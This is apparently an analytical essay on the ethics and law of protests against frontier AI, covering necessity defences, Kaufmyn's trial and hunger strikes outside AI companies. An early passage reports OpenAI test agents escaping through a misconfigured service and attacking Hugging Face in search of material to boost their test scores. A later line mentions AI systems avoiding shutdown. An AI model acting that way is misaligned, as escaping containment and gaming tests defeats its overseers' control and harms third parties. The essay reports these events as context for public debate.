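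Amodei, the Anthropic chief, fits neither camp. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Amodei's 2025 estimate of about a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", but that phrase covers disasters such as a large biological attack as well as extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build and govern it.

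In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). They were looking for material that would raise their test scores. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing while publicly reporting 27 incidents.

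These incidents make it harder to believe that companies can reliably contain what they build, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. OpenAI had misconfigured a service that the agents used to escape. In their complaint, the state's lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blame a flawed testing environment (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Carelessness with today's agents doesn't show that careful people couldn't control a superintelligence, but it does raise doubts about whether the people who try will be careful.

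Protesters don't have to persuade the many informed people who reject their belief before taking the danger seriously, and expert disagreement is a poor excuse for ignoring it. Suppose someone gives only a one-in-ten weight to experts who put the chance of extinction at 10%, and assumes that everyone else puts it at zero. The combined estimate is 1%, which is still more than eight times the risk of dying on American roads over ten years.

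But protesters have to show the same humility about the remedy. Many people who fear AI don't want to halt it. Amodei wants to slow the growth in AI's abilities, but also warns that refusing to build it could leave it to authoritarian powers. Protesters who cite worried experts as evidence of the danger, but ignore their warnings that stopping one company could make things worse, are deferring to experts selectively.

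Whether an act is justified can also depend on whether we judge it by the facts or by the person's evidence. Suppose a man sees smoke pouring from a neighbour's window, hears screams and breaks down the door, only to find people shooting a film. His evidence justified breaking the door, but the facts didn't, because nobody was in danger. If he had broken in to steal a television and happened to find a real fire, the facts would have justified forcing the door, although his evidence gave him no reason to.

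It is fairer to judge protesters by the evidence they have than by how things turn out, because people can act only on the evidence they have. A harmless superintelligence wouldn't show that everyone who sat in a doorway in 2026 acted wrongly, and a catastrophe wouldn't vindicate someone who believed in the danger because of a slogan and never examined that belief. The evidence standard is demanding because the evidence includes disagreement among competent people, and anyone who spends most of their time among fellow activists should allow for that. Someone who meets the standard is still responsible for the harm a mistake causes, just as the man in the example still owes his neighbour a door. This is one reason for protesters to act openly and answer for what they do.

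### Have lawful channels failed?

Philosophers often call civil disobedience a last resort. As Muller (2026) explains in *Liberal, Republican and Deliberative Democratic Civil Disobedience*, Rawls did not require protesters to exhaust every legal avenue first. He thought they could reasonably conclude that further appeals were pointless if a majority had repeatedly shown itself indifferent. His last-resort condition therefore depends on whether further lawful effort is still worthwhile.

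Several events in November 2026 suggest that it is. Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. More than 1,100 AI company employees had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on pacing automated AI development.

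Governments were acting too. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In its suit, California asks a court to order OpenAI to end what the state calls a public nuisance and accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman earlier in the year, accusing them of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The nonprofits' lawsuit comes closest to what blockaders want. Its introduction includes the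 sentence "Defendants must be stopped," and it seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

None of this yet limits how powerful a model any company may build. Amodei's plan needs Congress to act, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. The Altman and Brockman limits would depend on agreement between companies, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, soon objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's suggested measure is easy to game. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown in September.

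A more basic doubt is whether companies should be drafting the limits at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race, and asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself. OpenAI's record gives that worry some support. In April, after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". But Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* lists the occasions on which OpenAI has worked against regulation. The company lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for frontier AI companies, which the governor vetoed. It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, provided that it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm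 recklessly or intentionally. (The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.)

Lawsuits may not change the companies' incentives much. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and must prove the number of violations at trial. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would come to $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much about every eight minutes at the $25 billion annual revenue rate it last reported in April. If the state wins an order to change how OpenAI tests its agents, that would matter far more than the fines.

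The protest movement has enough potential public support that it can't easily claim lawful persuasion is hopeless. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Platformer cites another survey, from earlier in 2026, in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. Americans also voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November. But protesters can reasonably ask why this concern has led to so few laws.

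The remaining claim is that lawful channels are too slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and warns that AI could become enormously powerful in the several years that Congress can take to act. How much this delay matters depends on how soon powerful AI is expected. Christiano's warning covers the next three years. In a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That timeline would leave room for several elections and a treaty.

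Short timelines support lawbreaking less than they seem to, because a protester who thinks the law is too slow still needs a reason to think that breaking it would be quicker. A blockade meant to persuade the government faces the same slow legislature as a petition, so it helps only if it makes the legislature act sooner. A blockade meant to stop the work itself avoids that delay, but it would have to keep one company closed while its rivals carried on.

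As of December 2026, then, saying that institutions have failed is an exaggeration. They have taken up the issue, some seriously, but nothing they have done would stop a company that could build a superintelligence next year from doing so. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years has good grounds for thinking the response too slow, but someone who shares Erdil's forecast doesn't.

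### The democratic objection

Even a protester who is right about all of this is deciding for other people. Markovits writes that disobedience in a democracy "carries a taint of autocracy", and good intentions don't remove it, because well-meaning people can also overstep their authority. In the early 1960s, the leaders of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament feared nuclear weapons as much as AI protesters fear superintelligence, but they rejected civil disobedience because they thought it undemocratic to force a minority view on the government.

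Polls give AI protesters only partial support. If most Americans see a real risk of extinction, the protesters aren't a minority on that point. But people who see a moderate risk may want better testing or a liability law rather than a ban, and they haven't all agreed to let Stop AI choose the policy.

Markovits tries to answer the objection from within democratic theory. On the view of democracy he relies on, people who lose a vote can still regard the result as partly their own because they took part in arguing and deciding. For this to work, a democracy needs stable institutions that don't constantly reopen every question. But that stability also lets parties, legislatures and newspapers keep an issue off the agenda long after citizens have come to care about it. Sometimes a policy grew out of something smaller without anyone deciding on it. Markovits calls such cases democratic deficits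 and argues that disobedience can help to repair them by shocking a complacent public into reconsidering the issue.

This permission lets protesters pressure a society to reconsider a policy, but not force it to change the policy. Once the public has taken up the question, disobedience is no longer justified, even if the public keeps the policy. A democratic deficit doesn't exist merely because protesters lost an argument or because a majority would prefer something else. Markovits looks for a policy option that has significant support but that no major party adopts and the mainstream press ignores, and for signs that lawful protest has made no difference.

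The case for protest against frontier AI would once have passed this test easily. No legislature had voted to let a few companies try to build superintelligence, and when two people protested outside Google DeepMind in 2023, hardly anyone was debating whether to stop development. By late 2026 the test is much harder to pass. A prime minister, two state attorneys general and the heads of the leading companies are all arguing about how to restrain AI, and reporters cover the protests. Trump's refusal to back an international slowdown looks more like a political defeat than a blocked debate. Protesters may still have a narrower complaint that proposals from governments and companies mostly concern how to build very powerful AI safely, while a permanent ban on superintelligence receives much less consideration.

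Markovits also thinks the case for disobedience is stronger in countries where the law is hard to change, such as the United States, than in those where it is easier, such as Britain. That would give Stop AI in San Francisco a somewhat stronger case than a similar group in London, where a government with a majority can pass a bill fairly quickly.

The nuclear campaign's later history shows why AI protesters may find this defence unsatisfying. In the 1980s the campaign reversed its position and endorsed disobedience. The Labour Party adopted the campaign's policy of unilateral disarmament for the 1983 election and lost badly, and the missiles arrived anyway. Markovits counts this as a success of a kind, because the government had to defend its policy in public for the first time to that extent. Most people who blockade AI companies want the companies to stop, and those who expect extinction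 would take little comfort from a well-informed debate that failed to prevent it. But if they rely on Markovits's justification, they also have to accept its limit when the public decides against them.

One problem for the theory, according to Muller, is that it is hard to tell whether citizens merely disagree with a decision or are so remote from it that it is no longer theirs. Muller also doubts Markovits's suggestion that protesters may do better without a specific alternative, since a clear proposal can attract attention and get people arguing. PauseAI and Stop AI do well on this point because their proposals, a moratorium and a ban, are easy to understand and debate.

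The political theorist William Smith reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. A chapter of his *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013) covers disobedience against "deliberative inertia", in which public debate is stuck and doesn't take up an important issue. According to Muller, Smith holds that protesters can show an issue is urgent by pointing to irreversible consequences, and that disobedience may be justified when the people who will suffer have almost no influence on the decision. Muller's example is a rich country whose pollution harms people abroad. Extinction would be irreversible, and people in Lagos or Jakarta have no vote on what a company does in San Francisco.

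Smith also allows coercion only as a way to gain publicity and restart debate. In a later article, *Deliberation in an Age of (Un)Civil Resistance* (2020), he adds that disruptive activists should ensure, as far as possible, that the burden of a protest falls on the people responsible for the problem, because careless disruption breeds resentment and helps opponents discredit the cause. A sit-in at a company's entrance mostly meets this condition.

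The political theorist Guy Aitchison is more permissive. In *Domination and Disobedience* (2018), he objects that Markovits and Smith trust debate too much, because powerful interests can distort it. He would allow coercion, even in a democracy, against domination that is both intense and entrenched. Domination here means power over others that they can't control. It is intense when it threatens people's basic interests, including those of future people, and entrenched when it prevents good arguments from having their normal effect.

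If the protesters are right about the risk, the companies' power is certainly intense. It is much less clear that their power is entrenched. OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047 is consistent with entrenchment, but an elected governor vetoed that bill, and California's SB 53 requires frontier companies to be more transparent. OpenAI also hasn't been able to prevent two states from suing it. Aitchison proposes democratic constraints on coercive protest because movements can themselves become unaccountable powers, and a group as small as Stop AI would find it hard to show that it answers to the people it claims to protect.

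### The same argument in other hands

Protesters can test their reasoning by imagining people they disagree with using it. Anti-abortion activists believe that abortion kills innocent people who can't consent. From *Roe v. Wade* in 1973 until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, they also had an unusually good claim that ordinary politics had failed them, because the court had taken the basic question away from legislatures. On their own view, they satisfied every premise of the argument, and they satisfied the third better than AI protesters do now.

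Markovits accepts much of this. He suggests that *Roe*'s opponents may have had a democratic reason to disobey, because they had no other effective way to reopen the question. But he adds that the court may have been right about women's rights, and that those rights could outweigh this reason. If he is correct, this democratic justification for disobedience largely ended when the question returned to state politics in 2022, even for activists who lost there.

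Parents who refuse to vaccinate their children are usually conscientious objectors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from civil disobedients because objectors typically seek an exemption for themselves rather than a change in the law. Activists who blocked a vaccination clinic, by contrast, would be trying to stop other people from vaccinating. Decades of data show that routine childhood vaccines save far more lives than they endanger, so the activists' evidence wouldn't justify the blockade, even if they sincerely believed they were saving children. No comparable body of data supports or contradicts the claims of AI protesters.

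The evidence standard therefore separates AI protest from a blockade of a vaccination clinic, but not from anti-abortion protest, where people mostly disagree about the moral status of a fetus rather than about facts a study could settle. A Stop AI supporter who accepts a peaceful sit-in over AI should probably also accept one outside a legislature that permits abortion. The same reasoning doesn't extend to blockading an abortion clinic, because that can keep a patient from urgent care.

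The hardest comparison is with people who want AI to go faster. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that Amodei thinks AI could soon cure. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause 40 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, and leaving future generations aside, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Nobody knows whether it would. Someone who sincerely doubted it could use the same four steps, with regulators as the people imposing a deadly risk, to justify chaining the doors of the agency that enforced a pause.

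Few AI protesters would accept that, so they can't rely on a principle that lets sincere people block a door until they get their way. They could accept a short, open sit-in at the agency by people who wanted the public to reconsider the pause and then let the staff go back to work. They can claim roughly that much for themselves outside an AI company.

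## The necessity defence in court

Even a short, open sit-in at a company's door can lead to a criminal charge. Stop AI's members have tried to use the necessity defence against such charges, arguing that their crime was the only way to prevent a greater, imminent harm. A defendant who proves necessity is not guilty, so the defence appeals to people who believe they are saving lives, but courts rarely accept it from protesters.

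### What California law requires

California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires defendants to prove that:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their act didn't create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. They believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have believed so too.
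5. They hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency.

Defendants only have to show that each element is more likely true than not, but they lose the defence if they fail on any one. A judge who sees too little evidence for any element can keep the defence from the jury. In protest cases that ruling can matter more than anything said to the jury later, because it often determines whether jurors hear expert testimony about the danger.

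The defence works best for small, immediate emergencies. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), a homeless man had slept outside in Santa Ana, against a city ordinance, on a night when the shelters were full. The California Court of Appeal held that he could argue necessity to a jury, since he needed to sleep that night and had no lawful place to do it. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the court refused the defence to protesters at an abortion clinic because another person's exercise of a constitutional right can't be the harm that justifies breaking the law. No court has recognised a constitutional right to build superintelligence, so AI protesters can distinguish their case from *Garziano*.

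### *Schoon* and indirect disobedience

Federal courts in California are stricter. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, considered a protest at a tax office in Tucson, Arizona. About thirty people had splashed fake blood around the office and obstructed its work because they opposed American involvement in El Salvador. The court called this indirect civil disobedience and held that necessity can never excuse it.

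The judges argued that such protests fail several elements of the necessity defence. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as a legal harm, so the protesters had no greater evil to avert. Obstructing a tax office couldn't stop killings in El Salvador unless Congress then changed its policy. And since the protesters wanted Congress to act, they could always petition it, even if it was unlikely to listen.

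This last point is questionable, because a petition that is certain to fail is hardly an adequate alternative. The point about lawful policy also fits AI badly, since Stop AI objects to a private company's conduct, which Congress has never voted to approve. But the point about causation applies to most AI protests. If a blockade can prevent extinction only by persuading a legislature to ban superintelligence, then the legislature's action, rather than the blockade, would directly prevent it.

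*Schoon* leaves the necessity defence open to people who directly stop a particular harm. A blockader could try to use that exception by claiming to stop the dangerous research itself, but would need evidence that the blockade could stop it.

The ruling doesn't bind state courts, which try people for trespass under California law. Those courts have also been unreceptive to the necessity defence. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the law firm Duane Morris, describes one appeal. In another animal-rights prosecution, over an action against a poultry company, KQED reported that the court ruled before trial that the defence could not argue necessity.

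### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Guido Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. He, Wynd Kaufmyn and others sat down in front. The offices were closed that day, a Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group’s criminal trial*.

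OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Stop AI had wanted to argue necessity in court for some time. It had invited people to a trial planned for January 2025 over blockades the previous autumn, and said it would defend the blockades on the ground that OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". The defendants, including Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, readily admitted the blockade. They wanted a trial partly to publicise their cause.

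They also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The office had already tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. Altman's lawyers challenged the subpoena, and the court threw it out in December.

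Kaufmyn's trial began on 1 June 2026. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and the defence team hoped to subpoena Altman again, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn said calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. She had cited his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

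The jury heard from Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Judge Michael Begert therefore let the defence call an expert witness, but that doesn't prove he let jurors acquit on the ground of necessity. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's coverage mentions a jury instruction on necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn's fears did not persuade the jury that breaking the law was justified. This suggests that jurors considered the argument, but a news summary is weak evidence for a point of law.

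In June the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Mishaan said that Begert then dismissed the business-interference count because of concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

On 22 June, Kaufmyn announced that she had been sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, or work them off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports these details and says that Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but mentions no appeal against the convictions. The maximum sentence had been a year in jail.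 Kaufmyn began her sentence in August and spoke from the county jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. The programme described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

No San Francisco jury had tried either of her co-defendants by then. Police had jailed Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order by returning to OpenAI. He was free by June, when he spoke outside City Hall on the day Kaufmyn's trial began. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities attributed to the other co-defendant, Sam Kirchner. He missed a hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Kirchner had left Stop AI, whose members said he had assaulted one of them. They still hadn't seen him when the trial began.

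### The elements applied to the blockade

Kaufmyn can most easily show that she didn't contribute to the emergency. She also has a fairly good case that the blockade created no greater danger than the one she feared, since extinction would be far worse than inconvenience. A chained door can trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed and the police removed the chain the same day.

The requirement of an emergency is harder to meet. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". A necessity defence usually concerns a danger that leaves no time to seek help, and one to three years is a long time by that standard. The AI researcher David Krueger, who spoke in support of Kaufmyn, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Everyone could see the emergency if the gun were real, but a jury deciding whether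 AI posed one in February 2025 would have had to choose between experts.

The defendants also have difficulty showing that they had no adequate legal alternative. The police offered them a place to continue protesting a few feet away. Protesting on the sidewalk would have been nearly as good for persuading the public as blocking the doorway, though it would not have kept the company shut. Kaufmyn later said that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". That plan is sensible, but it makes it harder to argue that only a blockade would work.

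It would be unfair to judge Kaufmyn's alternatives in February 2025 by what became available later. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Someone who blockades OpenAI now would have to explain why such lawsuits are inadequate, perhaps because they are too slow.

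Her defence is weakest on whether a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary to prevent the harm. Chaining the front door of closed offices was very unlikely to interrupt AI development. Even if she had blockaded OpenAI on a working day, its rivals would have carried on. Holding the protest on a Saturday made it safer, which helps with the element about creating danger, but made it even less plausible as a way to stop research.

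Reichstadter defended the blockades by saying that they had "gotten attention around the world". Even if they had, attention prevents extinction only if other people act on it, which is the causal gap that *Schoon* identified. Better evidence of AI's dangers wouldn't close this gap. Russell could tell the jury that superintelligence might be catastrophic, and Altman could have confirmed that he had said so himself, but neither could show that locking the door would prevent a catastrophe. A juror could therefore accept the most alarming forecast and still reject the defence.

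### When the case turns on intent

Protesters who can't prove necessity may still be able to argue that they lacked the intent a crime requires. In the animal-rights appeal that Duane Morris describes, the court rejected necessity but held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue a mistake of law. The defendant had believed that necessity made the planned conduct lawful, and had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that supported this belief. An honest mistake like this can negate the intent needed for conspiracy or for trespass with intent to interfere with a business.

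The jury convicted Kaufmyn of the second of those crimes, among others. Reichstadter's speech about a "right of necessity" might be evidence that the protesters sincerely thought they were acting lawfully. But a defendant has to hold that belief in good faith, which activists will find harder to show once courts have repeatedly told them that necessity doesn't cover their protests. Winning on this ground would also be a modest victory, because it would depend on the defendant having misunderstood the law.

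Intent was central to another San Francisco trial that summer. In 2024, pro-Palestinian demonstrators had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours. On 2 July 2026, a jury found seven of them guilty of several misdemeanours but could not agree on the most serious charge, felony conspiracy, according to American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’*. The defendants called this a partial victory, and for them it was, since a felony conviction can bring a much heavier sentence. But the jury did not acquit them of conspiracy, and prosecutors can usually retry a charge after a hung jury.

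### British climate trials

Judges in England have also made very different decisions about what climate protesters may argue. In one trial of five Just Stop Oil supporters over a planned airport protest, Judge MacAdam withdrew the defences of necessity and reasonable excuse, the second of which Parliament wrote into the offence of public nuisance. He also withdrew self-defence from one defendant, Ella Ward, because there was "no immediate threat". The defendants could only deny the charge, and the jury heard no expert evidence about the climate, according to the left-wing news site The Canary. The jury convicted Ward and three others.

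Two Just Stop Oil supporters faced similar limits after spraying orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford, in 2023. Before their trial, Judge Gledhill barred them from arguing that a conviction would disproportionately restrict their right to protest, or that they believed the building's owners would have consented. He suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, and warned that they might otherwise go to prison. Just Stop Oil (2026) reported that they received suspended sentences in September 2026. Defendants facing that choice have a strong reason to plead guilty even if they think they did nothing wrong.

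Other juries have heard more. The Canary quotes an acquitted Just Stop Oil supporter who thanked the prosecution for agreeing to facts about climate change, and the judge for letting the jury decide whether the defendants had a reasonable excuse. The reasonable excuse defence is broader than California's necessity defence because an excuse can be reasonable even if the act prevented no harm.

On 31 October 2025, Just Stop Oil (2025) announced the acquittal of three supporters who had sprayed orange powder on Stonehenge. The three had used devices made for the Hindu festival of Holi, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Audrey Cherryl Mogan and Gerard Pitt secure acquittals for Just Stop Oil* (2025). Their lawyers relied heavily on free speech. One told the jury that the law protects even expression that people find shocking, and another urged jurors to "stand up and protect" that freedom.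 Jurors could accept the free speech argument without believing that the protest would reduce emissions. The acquittals therefore offer little support for a necessity defence, though they show that jurors can be sympathetic to a protest that caused widespread outrage.

These cases differ in the charges, the risks and the damage, so they are a poor test of how a judge's rulings affect the outcome. Still, if a judge lets jurors hear only whether the defendants did the act, the jurors have very little opportunity to consider why.

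### What a verdict shows

Both sides overstated the importance of Kaufmyn's trial. Stop AI said that it would be the first time ordinary jurors were asked about the threat of extinction from AI. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". The jurors only had to decide whether Kaufmyn had committed four misdemeanours. They could have convicted her whether or not they believed that AI might kill everyone, and even if they admired her courage.

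A conviction shows that the prosecution proved the offence and that no defence the jury heard succeeded, but it doesn't establish that the act was morally wrong. The Freedom Riders also broke laws and went to jail, and few people now think they were wrong to do what they did.

Acquittals are harder to interpret because jurors don't give reasons. They may doubt a witness, accept a defence, or refuse to punish someone they admire. English law has long protected jurors who refuse to convict for that last reason. In 2023 Trudi Warner stood outside a climate trial in London with a sign about jurors' absolute right to acquit according to their conscience. The authorities pursued her for contempt of court, but the High Court dismissed the case the following year (Cammiss and Hayes, 2024, *Holding a placard outside court isn’t illegal, judge rules*). A verdict of conscience reflects the views of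 only twelve people, so it is some evidence of public sympathy for a defendant but not much evidence about whether the protest was justified.

Moral necessity can also be broader than legal necessity. Suppose an engineer discovers that a dam will collapse in two years, that today is the last chance to prevent it, and that nobody in authority will listen. She may well be justified in trespassing to fix it, although a court might find the collapse too distant to count as an emergency. AI protesters can fairly complain that a strict test of imminence excludes dangers that people must act on early. The causal requirement is harder for them to dismiss, because the engineer's own act prevents the collapse. If the blockade is meant to persuade, the protesters need the justification for civil disobedience instead.

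An acquittal in an AI case wouldn't make later blockades lawful. A jury's verdict applies only to the charges against the defendant. It doesn't change the law of trespass or bind another jury, and the police could arrest the same person for doing the same thing the next morning. Only a legislature or a higher court could permit such blockades generally, and a higher court would probably limit its ruling to particular facts.

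In the United States, prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, so higher courts seldom get to rule on the defence after a win at trial. In England, the attorney general can ask the Court of Appeal to clarify the law after an acquittal, without changing the verdict. The attorney general did this after a jury acquitted a climate protester who had argued that the owners of the damaged property would have consented if they had understood the climate crisis. In 2024 the court ruled that facts about climate change were irrelevant to that defence, which made it much harder for later protesters to use.

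## Hunger strikes

A hunger strike outside an AI company is usually as lawful as a picket, so strikers seldom need a defence in court. Both give the company reasons to change course, but a hunger strike also confronts it with the prospect that the striker will be badly hurt or die.

People once fasted to settle private disputes. Shwaikh and Gould recount in *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* (2023) that in early Ireland, a person with an unpaid debt or other grievance could fast on the wrongdoer's doorstep. If the wrongdoer let the faster die, the law held him responsible and made him compensate the family. Peasants in British India fasted at moneylenders' doors to gain more time to repay, and continued after the government banned the practice in 1861. The Irish custom had force because letting someone starve outside one's home was a disgrace. AI protesters also fast outside their targets'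 offices, but an employee can ignore a stranger more easily than a villager could ignore a neighbour.

### The strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025. He had fasted for 14 days in 2022 to press a Florida mayor to declare a climate emergency. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left a letter with the lobby guard asking to meet Amodei and said he would fast until Amodei agreed. Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he stopped after 30 days without a response from the company.

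Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same. He fainted about a week into the fast and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued for a while, but the London strike also ended without a response.

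Trazzi later released a documentary about the protest. His announcement post, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, cites coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* had expected Reichstadter's strike to reach almost nobody who didn't already agree. This prediction was too pessimistic about the press, but nobody measured whether the coverage changed any reader's mind.

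Elliot Callender's strike outside Anthropic, which began on 23 November 2026, has more elaborate terms. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) gives eight conditions, any one of which would end it:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
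3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
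7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set.

The warning is the only demand that Anthropic could meet by itself and still have a business. Users would read why acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, how long researchers have discussed human extinction, and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic agreed, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

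A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several people sat with Callender at a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho reported on the strike.

On the strike's eighth day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Nothing links the delay to Callender, and such a delay would not meet any of the eight conditions.

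### Sincerity and blackmail

In *Fragility as strength* (2021), Guy Aitchison considers the ethics of hunger strikes. He discusses their communicative, coercive and expressive roles in a 2022 interview with Faculti about the article. The AI strikes play all three roles, and each role needs a different defence.

Going without food for a month shows that a protester is sincere, but not that the protester's belief is true, and onlookers may read the fast as a sign of illness. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had no good way to tell legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm" and thought Reichstadter's strike was closer to the latter.

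The expressive role matters most to strikers who feel they must act on their beliefs whatever the result. Reichstadter wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real." A strike can succeed as expression even if nobody responds, but that is a weak reason to risk one's life.

Hunger strikers are often frank about trying to coerce their targets. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days to pressure the company. *Hunger strike*, an activist manual from Beautiful Trouble, says that refusing food can "force a powerful target to concede".

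According to an essay in Inquest, a publication about imprisonment, Gandhi saw his own fasts as pleas to his fellow Indians, but condemned the hunger strikes of the suffragettes and Irish republicans as coercive and tantamount to blackmail. His own fasts could also be coercive, because it is hard to freely refuse someone who may die if you do. In 1932 he fasted against separate electorates for the castes then called untouchable, and their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave in and accepted a compromise that he later denounced.

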